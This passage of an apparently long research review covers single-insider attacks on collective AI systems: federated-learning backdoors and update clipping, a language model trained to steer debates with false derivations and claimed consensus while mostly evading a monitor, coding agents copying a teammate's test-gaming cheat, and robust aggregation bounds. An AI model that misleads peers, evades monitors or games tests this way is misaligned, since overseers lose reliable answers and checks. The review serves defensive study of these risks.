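The experiments with one insider used small groups or assumed that the server would choose the insider at a suitable moment. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that a realistic system for mobile phones might have ten million participants or more and choose 100 to 1,000 each round. Even at 1,000 a round, any one phone would wait 10,000 rounds on average to be chosen. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that common tasks finish training in fewer rounds. A single dishonest phone may therefore never take part, although it gets more chances if the operator keeps updating the model after release.

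Sun and colleagues tested backdoors on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. The attackers tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Honest participants could also have those 7s, correctly labeled, whereas in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' work only the insider had images with the trigger. Attacks were much less effective when attackers made up under 1 percent of participants. Sun and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to control many participants to have reasonable success.

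Clipping the norm of each update helped even when one attacker took part in every round and knew the limit. In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates had a norm below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack and hardly affected the main task. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself but worked better when the server also added a little random noise.

Virat Shejwalkar and others argue in a 2022 paper that the threat of participants sending false gradients is unrealistic in practical federated learning. Farhadkhani and colleagues reply that false data can have the same effect and are plainly realistic, since people already post fake reviews and create fake accounts. This answers the objection for models that the theorem covers. It doesn't answer the point about dilution, because the amount of false data an insider needs grows so quickly with the size of the group.

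A large group gives little protection against an insider whose updates have no size limit. The insider scales up its update to offset the averaging, so adding participants only makes its turns less frequent. In the word prediction task, 8 dishonest participants out of about 80,000 were enough to average 50 percent backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. That is 0.01 percent of participants, far below the 1 percent at which Sun and colleagues saw attacks weaken. With 100 participants chosen per round, one of the eight would be chosen only about once in 100 rounds.

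Under a limit on update size, the number of participants an attacker controls does matter. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues added clipping and noise and raised the number of participants per round to 1,000, the attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 50 of them. One insider in such a round would presumably achieve very little. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that limits strict enough to stop the attack made the model noticeably worse at its main task, whereas Sun and colleagues found almost no such decline.

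The task may explain part of this disagreement. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping reduced a backdoor's accuracy from 90 to 26 percent on CIFAR-10 without reducing performance on the main task. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still reached about 60 to 70 percent accuracy. Sun and colleagues warn that their attack may not be the best possible within the limit.

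Many groups are also much smaller than a network of phones. If all 71 sites in the tumor project contributed to every round, one insider would make up 1.4 percent of the group and would never have to wait to be selected. Findings about millions of phones are weak evidence about the safety of such a group.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) provide recent evidence on small groups in *SoK*, a review of attacks in which several participants plant a backdoor together. Earlier papers credited the success of these attacks to how the attackers split the trigger among themselves. Lian and colleagues suspected that the attacks succeeded because there were more attackers, so they also ran the experiments with only one. Each group had 100 participants, and the server chose ten at random in each of 200 rounds, so one insider took part in about 20 rounds. The insiders did not scale up their updates, and there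 was no defense. The table shows the percentage of inputs on which the backdoor worked at the end of the attack and after 100 more rounds with only honest participants.

| Images and type of network | One insider, at the end | One insider, 100 rounds later | Four insiders, at the end | Four insiders, 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple network | 86.7 | 81.6 | 99.3 | 97.5 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 41.5 | 18.4 | 92.0 | 67.3 |
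| Clothing, simple network | 63.9 | 62.3 | 97.8 | 96.1 |
| Clothing, convolutional network | 29.9 | 19.0 | 94.4 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 | 17.2 | 87.0 | 53.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3 | 23.7 | 81.1 | 60.8 |

One insider in 100 can plant a backdoor without an oversized update, but much less reliably than in the experiments with scaling. The kind of network matters as much as the number of insiders. On the simple networks, a single insider's backdoor hardly faded.

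Lian and colleagues also compared four attackers who each sent one scaled update with a single attacker who sent four. After 100 honest rounds, the single attacker's backdoor success rate was only 6.1 percentage points lower. So the number of malicious updates that enter the model seems to matter more than the number of participants who send them. Most of the 19 earlier studies in the review report the share of malicious participants but not how often they took part. To compare a real system with these studies, an assessor should estimate how many turns one member will get while the model is in use and how large each update may be.

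Clipping gave uneven protection against updates of ordinary size. With four insiders, clipping and noise almost eliminated the backdoor on digits, but on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 they reduced its success rate only from 87 to 71 percent. Three stricter defenses, which compare or filter the individual updates, cut it to between 9 and 28 percent. Lian and colleagues did not test these defenses against a single insider, whose attack would presumably have been less successful.

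## Debating language models: how one member talks the others round

A server can cap the size of a model update because an update is a list of numbers. In a debate, the insider contributes an argument instead, and the argument's effect depends on how the other models respond to it.

### From first answers to a vote

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure that later experiments on insiders adopted. Copies of a language model answer a question independently, then read each other's reasoning and revise their answers over a fixed number of rounds.

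In one of their examples, two copies had to work out how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. In the first round, one copy got this right, while the other set up a wrong equation, tried a few values and settled on 225. In the second round, the mistaken copy adopted the correct number of rubies but counted 245 emeralds instead of 280, which gave 560. In the third round, it accepted the other's whole solution, so both final answers were 595.

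Three copies of a model debating for two rounds got 82 percent of arithmetic problems right, compared with 67 percent for a single copy and 69 percent for a majority vote without discussion. In some debates, every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one. Du and colleagues found the models rather "agreeable", perhaps because of their training on human feedback. Instructions that made the models hold on to their own solutions more firmly led to longer debates and better answers.

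An insider can exploit the same agreeableness. In one debate from experiments by Ju and colleagues, three honest models and an insider had to add up 1, 2, 3 and 4. The insider's target was 12. In the first round, all three honest models chose 10. The insider wrote that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 12, dismissed the other options, and announced a "final consensus" on 12 before anyone had replied. In the second round, one honest model wrote that it agreed with this calculation and switched to 12, although the other two had told it 10.

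The number of members the insider must win over depends on whose votes count. In a group of three where the insider's vote counts, the insider needs to persuade only one other member. In Ju and colleagues' debates, only the three honest members' votes count, so the insider must persuade two of them.

### The answer and the argument

The insider in that debate both stated an answer and gave a reason for it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each separately, in debates among three honest copies of a model. When one copy disagreed with a peer, they showed it the peer's full message, only the final answer, only the reasoning, or no message. They then measured how far each version shifted that copy's preference from its earlier answer toward the peer's.

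They express the shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. For Qwen3.5-9B, which Ju and colleagues also use for the honest members in their experiments, the bare answer shifted the log-odds by 0.59 and the reasoning by 1.31. If a reader initially gives the peer's answer a 20 percent chance, the bare answer would raise that to 31 percent and the reasoning alone to 48 percent. The two effects are nearly additive for this model, so the full message would raise it to 63 percent and the reader would switch.

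Reasoning accounted for 69 percent of the two effects combined for Qwen3.5-9B and 60 percent for Gemma-4-E4B. These shares may be somewhat too high because Batra and colleagues removed only the line with the final answer, and the remaining derivation usually reveals that answer. But the result fits Hao and colleagues' earlier finding that a plausible false explanation made GPT-4o adopt a peer's wrong answer more often.

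An insider can persuade the others with an unsound argument. In another of Ju and colleagues' debates, on a question involving a differential equation, the insider wrote down the equation 2r² + 3r − 2 = 0, gave its roots as 1 and −2 instead of ½ and −2, and presented its target answer as the result. All three honest models eventually chose that answer.

A model that explains why it changed its answer may not have checked the argument. Batra and colleagues made models answer before they had written any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B members that went on to change their answer in a debate, 65 percent already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22 percent of those that changed their answer while reconsidering alone. The corresponding figures were 52 and 35 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and 49 and 13 percent for Gemma-4-E4B. The honest model that "agreed" with the false sum may therefore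 have settled on 12 before it wrote anything about the calculation.

### Numbers, length, reputation and repetition

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that reads the opinions of five peers once and then decides alone. They secretly instructed some of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy collapsed once there were three, a majority. When all five argued for the wrong answer, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10 percent of the time.

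A single insider can falsely claim that a majority agrees with it, even though it can't form one alone. Ju and colleagues list false claims of consensus among the techniques their insider learned, along with false derivations and confident assertion. They did not measure how much each technique contributed.

A single dishonest peer can also gain influence by writing more. When Ko and colleagues lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, the deciding model's accuracy fell on most tasks. On questions about social bias, Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 percentage points. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points when the question contained enough information to answer it, but hardly any when it didn't. Arguments written by more capable models tended to lower accuracy more.

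Claims of expertise had mixed effects. When three dishonest peers stressed their experience, Qwen2.5 14B became less accurate on difficult exam questions, but Qwen2.5 7B was no easier to mislead. Batra and colleagues instead described the peer in the prompt, either as a professor or as an ordinary member of the public, with a good or a poor record on similar questions. The record mattered more than the title in all three models. For Qwen3.5-9B, changing the record from poor to good shifted the log-odds by 0.56, while changing the title shifted them by 0.08. A professor with a poor record influenced the models less than a peer with no description.

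An insider can call itself an expert, but it can't write its own entry in a record the group keeps of members' past answers. If the group displays these records, though, an insider could presumably answer honestly to earn trust, then lie when an important question comes up.

A model may also sway the others by refusing to change its answer. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated diagnoses of plants from photographs. Grok-4.20-Fast revised its verdict in only 1.3 percent of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet its reasoning was the stated cause of 324 changes in Qwen-VL's verdicts. Models can settle on an answer before they explain it, so these stated causes are only weak evidence of why the verdicts changed.

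Finally, an insider can repeat its case in every round. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult exam questions fell from 56 to 27 percent after three turns of misleading persuasion, and rose from 56 to 94 percent after three turns of persuasion toward the right answer. The test doesn't show what repetition alone would do in a group, because there was only one listener, with no honest peers to contradict the persuader, and later turns may have added new arguments.

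### Persuaders that follow instructions

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used an ordinary language model as the insider, instructed to convince the others of a wrong answer. It debated two honest models for three rounds, on sets of 100 questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The group's accuracy was between 10 and almost 40 percent lower than when all the models were honest.

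The insider's vote counted, so part of this loss would have happened without any persuasion. If three honest models are each right 70 percent of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 78 percent of the time. If an insider that always votes for a wrong answer replaces one of them, the majority is right only when both remaining models are, which happens 49 percent of the time. The real loss would be smaller because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, but a fall in group accuracy is still a poor measure of persuasion.

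The change between the first and last rounds is a better measure, because the insider's vote counts in both. For GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points, and agreement with the insider rose by 28 to 40 points. For GPT-4o, agreement with the insider fell on all four sets of questions, and accuracy rose on two of them. But the insider in the GPT-4o groups appears to have been GPT-4o as well, so the model may have been bad at persuading others rather than good at resisting persuasion.

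When Amayuelas and colleagues extended the debates to as many as nine rounds, honest models that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger groups, with up to six members, were more accurate overall but lost about as much accuracy from round to round as smaller ones.

The insider became more persuasive when it wrote several arguments and sent the one that a separate scoring model rated as most convincing. On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4o's accuracy had risen by 2.6 points over the original debates, but it fell by 5 points when the insider chose its arguments this way.

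*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage from one persuasive member. Accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percent, and agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30 percent. Letting the insider look up documents could make its false arguments seem more credible, even when the search results were poor. Adding members or debate rounds did not reliably help either.

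### An insider trained on its own group

Other researchers then trained models to persuade, but most of this work used a single listener. Ju and colleagues trained an insider to win over a group. They first trained one model on transcripts of earlier debates to imitate the honest members, then trained the insider against it. During a real debate, the insider drafted eight messages in each round and sent the one that the imitating model predicted would work best.

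The test used 400 difficult multiple-choice questions, each debated three times, for 1,200 debates per attack. Ju and colleagues compared their insider with versions of the two prompted attacks and with three trained persuaders: ToMAP, P-RL, and one trained by direct preference optimization. Their monitor could flag one member as the insider or label all four honest. The table shows percentages.

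| Attack | Accuracy of the honest members | Monitor identified the insider | Target chosen and insider not identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | – | – |
| ToMAP | 60.1 | 59.6 | 21.1 |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8 | 27.1 | 33.5 |
| Kraidia and colleagues | 56.4 | 30.0 | 34.5 |
| Direct preference optimization | 53.5 | 40.2 | 36.9 |
| P-RL | 42.8 | 58.7 | 20.8 |
| Ju and colleagues | 25.4 | 13.0 | 68.5 |

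Under the trained insider's attack, the honest majority failed to choose the right option in 74.4 percent of debates. In at least 92 percent of these failures, the majority chose the insider's target, which is strong evidence that the insider steered it as well as making it less accurate.

Most of the effect came from training. An untrained insider with the same target and instructions left the honest members at 61.0 percent accuracy. Choosing the best of eight drafts lowered that to 55.2 percent, while training alone lowered it to 31.9 percent. On medical exam questions, the trained insider did more damage than P-RL with shorter messages, averaging 118 words per message compared with P-RL's 571.

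The monitor was weak. It ran on the same model as the honest members, did not know the right answer, and gave its verdict without written reasoning. It made false accusations in 20.5 percent of debates without an insider. If these fell evenly on the four members, it would accuse each of them in about 5 percent of those debates. Its 13.0 percent rate of identifying the insider is better than that, but not by much. A monitor that finds the insider's argument convincing is unlikely to recognize it as an attack, so a more capable model might do considerably better.

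### How far the attack result extends

Ju and colleagues made one of the three honest members easy to persuade by telling it to be "extremely suggestible". That member's suggestibility can't explain the whole result, because even if it had been wrong every time, the other two would have averaged only 38 percent correct.

The comparison with P-RL also gave the new insider an advantage, because it had trained on questions from the same collection as the test. P-RL had trained on questions about common misconceptions, and on 50 new questions of that kind the two attacks were about equally effective. On medical questions, which neither had trained on, honest accuracy fell from 84.0 percent to 45.3 percent under P-RL and 33.7 percent under the new insider. The new attack therefore still seems stronger, but by less than in the main result.

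The insider also lowered accuracy by 38 to 53 percentage points on four collections of questions it had never seen. When the experimenters reworded the honest members' instructions, the attack was still about nine tenths as effective.

It is much less certain that the attack works on other models, because Ju and colleagues tested this only in the game where members try to gather at one position. There, an insider trained to prevent agreement was the strongest attack against four of six other models. It cut agreement from 96 to 21 percent for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the six, so size alone did not protect a model. For Gemma-3-12B, agreement fell only from 94 to 75 percent, and the insider did no better than it had before its reinforcement training. This insider had no target position, so the results don't show that the debate insider could steer other models toward a chosen answer. No experiment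 tested the trained debate insider against a leading commercial model.

The insider also couldn't choose which wrong option to defend. An insider that could pick the most plausible one might succeed more often, while one that wanted a particular outcome might have to defend something implausible. The experiment also doesn't cover the many real decisions, such as which supplier to choose, that have no single right answer to check an argument against.

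The attack requires some preparation. The insider knew the honest members' instructions, learned from past debates and refined its technique in about 3,000 live ones. About 3,000 recorded debates were enough to build an almost equally good imitation of the honest members. Withholding transcripts from members would make this harder, though an insider could still record the debates it takes part in.

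### When honest members hold their ground

A lone dissenter usually loses an honest debate. Batra and colleagues looked at groups of three that began split two to one and ended unanimous. Depending on the model, 73 to 83 percent of these groups settled on the majority's original answer. But an insider, unlike an honest dissenter, can't be persuaded to give up.

Most models in Ko and colleagues' experiment withstood one dishonest peer, which seems to conflict with the collapse that Ju and colleagues found. But Ko and colleagues' deciding model also heard from four honest peers and read the arguments once, whereas each honest member in Ju and colleagues' debates heard from only two honest peers, over three rounds. Ko and colleagues' dishonest peers also followed instructions without any training in persuasion. In Ju and colleagues' own test, an untrained insider lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage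 points. The evidence therefore suggests that models often resist an untrained dishonest peer, but it doesn't show that they resist one trained to persuade.

Honest discussion can correct errors, as in the treasure chest example, but the gains over voting may be small. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, debate beat a vote on the first answers by about 1 percentage point for two models, and the third model's gain was too small to be sure of. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* found that models often switched from right to wrong answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and that accuracy could fall even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

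Debate also makes members more likely to be wrong together. Compared with members that reconsidered alone, debating members agreed unanimously on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often. Batra and colleagues express this loss of independence as an effective number of voters:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between members' errors on the same question. Three members count as three voters if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the members disagreed at first, they counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone.

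These groups had no insider, but the result may explain why the honest models in Amayuelas and colleagues' longer debates did not recover. Once the members agree on the insider's answer, there may be no one left to object. An outside observer also learns little from their agreement, since three matching answers may all come from one argument.

### Steering by example

Agents that share their work can influence each other without arguing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the problem. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the faulty test. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna broke this rule in 7 percent of cases when they worked alone.

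In a team, agents could also read their teammates' earlier code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. In one experiment, Vaid varied how many accepted cheats this record contained. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

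The starting rate of 44 percent probably reflects a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, cheating occurred in 30 of 68 agents that saw this sentence but no other agent's work, and in 4 of 68 that saw only an empty record. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

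The cheater's example was enough to lead other agents to cheat. When the cheater also recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. An explanation may add little when the code already shows how to pass the test.

Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from influencing other agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The effect could also carry over to a new task. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 percent versus 32 percent.

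To test whether one cheater could affect a large group, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. The other 191 agents in each network made their own choices. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbors, without labels. On the first problem, when the planted honest agents gave no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

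The first cheater did not cause all of this. In the first round, at most six agents could have seen its code, but about 21 of the 191 agents (11 percent) cheated, so most of them must have started for some other reason. Vaid noticed that some agents cheated before any of their neighbors had, and tested one possible cause in a separate experiment. After seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 percent of agents cheated, while none did in an equally large team with an empty record. Every network had a planted cheater, so no control run showed how much cheating would have spread without one. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, apparently even with a planted cheater.

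The experiments with small records are better evidence of what a single cheater can do. When an unlabeled record showed that one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents (76 percent) cheated, compared with 14 percent of those who saw six honest failures. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced the number to 12 of 80, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the automatic check had accepted the cheat, with 82 percent of agents still cheating after a warning.

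An insider could use such an example to spread a forbidden method through a team, at least among models inclined to copy it. But each agent that copied this cheat also got a passing result, so the experiments don't show whether agents would copy an example that benefited only the insider.

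## Robust aggregation: what it guarantees and what it lets through

When members contribute numbers instead of arguments, the group's designer can choose a rule for combining them that limits any one member's influence. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no fixed weighted average does this. Each unit a member adds to its contribution moves the average by the same amount, no matter how extreme the contribution already is. Under robust aggregation, a member stops gaining influence once its contribution is extreme enough.

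### Rules that replace the average

The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if there is an even number of values. The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies these rules to each parameter of a model update separately.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, where each update is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. An average minimizes the total squared distance instead, so an update pulls on it harder the farther away it is. With unsquared distances, every update pulls equally hard, and the geometric median lies where the pulls cancel. The unsquared penalty that Farhadkhani and colleagues tested limits an insider for the same reason. A server can find the geometric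 median by starting from the average and repeatedly taking a new average, with each update weighted by one divided by its distance from the current point, until the point stops moving.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, selects one member's whole contribution. In a group of n members, the server

1. measures the squared distance from each contribution to every other;
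2. adds up the n − f − 2 smallest distances for each contribution, which gives its score;
3. uses the contribution with the lowest score.

Krum's score counts only the distances to a contribution's nearest neighbors, so that two insiders can't exploit it together. If it counted all the distances, one insider could send a contribution so distant that it pulled the average of all contributions far from the honest ones. The other could send that average, which would get the lowest score because the average always has the smallest total squared distance to the contributions. The proof that Krum works requires more than 2f + 2 members for f insiders, so a group needs at least five to withstand one. A variant called MultiKrum averages several of the contributions with the lowest scores.

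### One insider among five

Suppose four honest members report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which have a mean of 1.05. The fifth member is an insider, and the group sets f to 1. MultiKrum averages the best four contributions.

| Rule | Insider sends 100 | Insider sends 1.2 | Insider sends 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 20.84 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
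| Krum | 1.0 or 1.1 (tie) | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| MultiKrum | 1.05 | 1.125 | 0.975 |

When the insider sends 100, the trimmed mean drops that value and the lowest honest value, 0.9, then averages the remaining 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to get 1.1. The insider gets the same result by sending 1.2, which looks normal. The rule keeps the result between 1.0 and 1.1, but the insider can still choose any result in that range by sending a value between 0.9 and 1.2.

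The limit on the insider's influence loosens as honest members disagree more. With one insider and f set to 1, the insider can move the result within an interval as wide as the range of the honest reports divided by n − 2, which here is 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.1. If the honest members had reported 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, their mean would still be 1.05, but the insider could choose any result from 0.9 to 1.2.

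The insider's influence on the median depends instead on the gap between the two middle honest values. If four honest members report 0, 0, 2 and 2, the insider can put the median anywhere from 0 to 2, but can move the trimmed mean only between 0.67 and 1.33.

MultiKrum gives the best result in the table when the insider sends 100, because it rejects that value and keeps all four honest ones. It does worse against a careful insider, who can send a value just under 1.3, outside the honest range, so that MultiKrum rejects the honest 0.9 instead and returns almost 1.15. When the insider sends 1.2, the plain mean does better than any of the robust rules. A test that uses only absurd values can therefore rank the rules in the wrong order.

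### Agreement without a server

If a group has no server, each member must combine what it receives from its neighbors, and a Byzantine neighbor may send different values to different members. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, review the classical conditions under which honest members can still agree exactly:

- The group has at least 3f + 1 members, as with the Byzantine generals.
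- It exchanges messages for at least f + 1 rounds.
- The network's connectivity is greater than 2f. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would cut the network into separate parts.

To withstand one insider, a group therefore needs four members, two rounds and a connectivity of three. A connectivity of three means that any two members who aren't in direct contact have three separate routes between them. The insider can tamper with messages on only one route, so the receiver can trust the version that arrives by the other two. With only two routes, the receiver couldn't tell which version was genuine.

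These conditions show that a suitable procedure exists, but a particular group may not follow one. Procedures that reach exact agreement also pass messages across the whole network. Local trimming is simpler and, over many rounds, brings the members' values as close together as desired. In the best-known version, W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), each member compares its neighbors' values with its own. It discards the f highest values above its own and the f lowest below it, or all the values on a side that has fewer than f. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

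Trimming also discards honest values, so it needs a denser network. Suppose half the members hold 0, half hold 1, and nobody has more than f neighbors in the other half. Every member then discards everything it hears from the other half, and the two halves never agree, even if all members are honest.

A condition called r-robustness rules this out. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbors outside that group. W-MSR works if the network is (2f + 1)-robust and no honest member has more than f dishonest neighbors. Some member then hears at least 2f + 1 values from outside its group. Up to f of these may be dishonest and trimming may remove another f, which leaves at least one honest value to draw the groups together.

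Anand and Pappas give a necessary and sufficient condition for a similar filter. It covers every way of removing f members and dividing the rest into a left side, a right side and, optionally, a center. In each case, some member on the left or right must hear from at least f + 1 of the remaining members outside its own side. Anand and Pappas checked one network by going through every possible division and found that it could withstand four Byzantine members but not five. The number of divisions grows exponentially with the size of the network, so this check is practical only for small groups.

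The three greenhouse sensors fail all of these conditions. With f set to 1, the middle sensor would discard both of its neighbors' values and each end sensor would discard its only neighbor's. They would stay at 18, 20 and 25 degrees forever, so an insider couldn't influence them, but they would also gain nothing from the network.

In a suitable network, trimming prevents a member who never changes its value from pulling everyone else to that value, as it would under plain averaging. Suppose the five members from the example all hear each other, and the insider reports 1.2 in every round. Under plain averaging, the honest members would all end at 1.2. If they apply the trimmed mean to the five values, they all reach 1.1 after one round. From then on, the insider's 1.2 is the only value above 1.1, so every honest member discards it.

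### Trimming in reinforcement-learning teams

An unyielding insider of this kind took over the reinforcement-learning team in the 2021 attack. Researchers had already proposed in 2020 that a central coordinator do the trimming for everyone in such teams. In a later version, each honest agent trims for itself: for each parameter of the estimates, it discards the f highest and f lowest values it receives and averages the rest. In the earlier example, one joint action gives the insider a reward of 1 and its four teammates 0, and plain averaging pulled the teammates' estimates toward 1. With trimming, the teammates discard the insider's 1, and their estimates stay at 0.

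Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that the insider can push selected parameters of an estimate to the edge of what trimming allows. Each push is small, but together they can make the predicted reward badly wrong and keep honest agents from improving their policies.

A method developed in response to the 2021 attack trims using one number per neighbor instead. An honest agent combines each parameter list it receives with the features of the current state to get this number, an estimate of the neighbor's prediction error. The agent discards the f highest and f lowest errors, averages the rest, and uses the result to correct its own estimate. An insider can still send any list, but the list affects each correction only through that one number.

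With this method, the honest agents' estimates provably converge to a common value within fixed bounds. The proof requires estimates that are linear in the features, at most f Byzantine neighbors for each honest agent, and a (2f + 1)-robust network. If the insider's policy settles, the honest agents' policies end up near a local optimum for the honest team. Figura and colleagues offer experiments but no such proof for the neural-network version.

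The filter works only on messages, so the insider can still affect the environment through its actions. The honest agents learn to do as well as they can in that environment, but they may do much worse than they could without the insider.

### The error that no rule can avoid

Suppose five members report 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the group must withstand one insider. If the insider sent the 1, the four honest members agree on 0, so the rule should return 0. If the insider sent one of the zeros, the honest mean is 0.25. The rule receives the same reports in both cases, so it must return 0 in the second case too, where it is wrong by 0.25.

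The same argument works for any group in which n − f members report 0 and f report 1. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, state the general result:

worst-case squared error ≥ f / (n − 2f) × variance of the honest contributions

The variance is the average squared distance of the honest contributions from their mean. In the group of five, the squared error is 1/16 and the variance is 3/16, so their ratio equals the 1/3 given by the formula. The result assumes that n is greater than 2f, that the rule guarantees an error within some fixed multiple of the honest spread, and that the rule takes only the contributions as input. A server could also check the updates against trustworthy data, but operators often have none.

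The same example gives a bound in terms of the largest disagreement between two honest members:

worst-case error ≥ f / (n − f) × largest honest disagreement

For one insider among eleven, this is the tenth that Farhadkhani and colleagues derive from a 2021 theorem by El-Mhamdi and others.

The square root of the variance formula gives the error in standard deviations of the honest contributions. With one insider, the error is at least 0.58 in a group of five, 0.24 in a group of 20 and 0.12 in a group of 71. With four insiders in a group of 20, it is again at least 0.58. These figures are worst cases for the best possible rule, so an insider will often achieve less, but a rule used in practice may allow more.

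Bareilles and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits on the worst-case squared error of two common rules. In a group of 20 with one insider, Krum's worst-case error is between 0.9 and 6.2 times the variance of the honest members' contributions. MultiKrum's is between 0.2 and 1.9 times that variance when it averages 19 contributions. Krum does poorly partly because it returns a single member's contribution, which normally lies about one standard deviation from the mean even when nobody attacks. Its upper limit is only slightly lower than the 6.3 that follows from the formula in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). Practitioners had long preferred MultiKrum to Krum, but its upper limit here is the first proof that it is robust.

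More training doesn't remove this error, because the honest members disagree in every round. More data does help if the disagreement comes only from chance. Yin and colleagues study m members who each hold k examples drawn independently from the same source, with a share α of the members dishonest. For strongly convex problems, which have a single best solution that training can reliably find, no method can guarantee an error below roughly

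α / √k + 1 / √(km)

The first term comes from the dishonest members and the second from chance. If one of 100 members is an insider, the first term is a tenth of the second. One insider among many members with interchangeable data therefore adds little to the error that chance already causes. The trimmed mean comes close to this limit for strongly convex problems. The median does too, unless each member has few examples compared with the number of members.

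Hospitals whose patient populations differ don't meet this assumption. Collecting more records from each hospital makes those differences clearer instead of averaging them away, so the variance in the first formula never falls to zero.

### Small pushes in the same direction

An error that looks small compared with the spread of the honest gradients can still reverse the direction of training. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. If two dishonest members send −4 and −2, the median of all five values is −0.1, so the parameter moves the wrong way. One insider is enough if the honest gradients are −0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Their mean is also 0.1, but if the insider sends any value below −0.1, the median becomes −0.1.

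Krum has its own weakness in large models. The random errors in two honest gradients usually point in unrelated directions, so the squared distance between the gradients is about twice the squared distance from either one to their common center. A vector near the center is closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other, so Krum selects it. If the errors are much larger than the true gradient, such a vector can point the wrong way and still be selected. In *Fall of Empires*, the dishonest members send a small multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed. By the same distance argument, a single insider could do this too, but it would need to know or guess the honest average.

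This is consistent with the proof for Krum, which assumes that the true gradient is large compared with the honest members' errors. In a group of five with one insider, the gradient must be more than 4.2 times the typical honest member's error, by Blanchard and colleagues' formula. Members can reduce their errors by computing each gradient from more examples. But the true gradient shrinks toward zero as training approaches its goal, so the condition must eventually fail.

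Trimming each parameter separately also lets small shifts add up to a large one. An insider that can move each of 10,000 parameters by 0.05 can move the whole model by 0.05 × √10,000 = 5. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the median and the trimmed mean can have an error √d times as large as that of the best rules, where d is the number of parameters. This is the worst case if we assume only that honest updates have limited variance in every direction.

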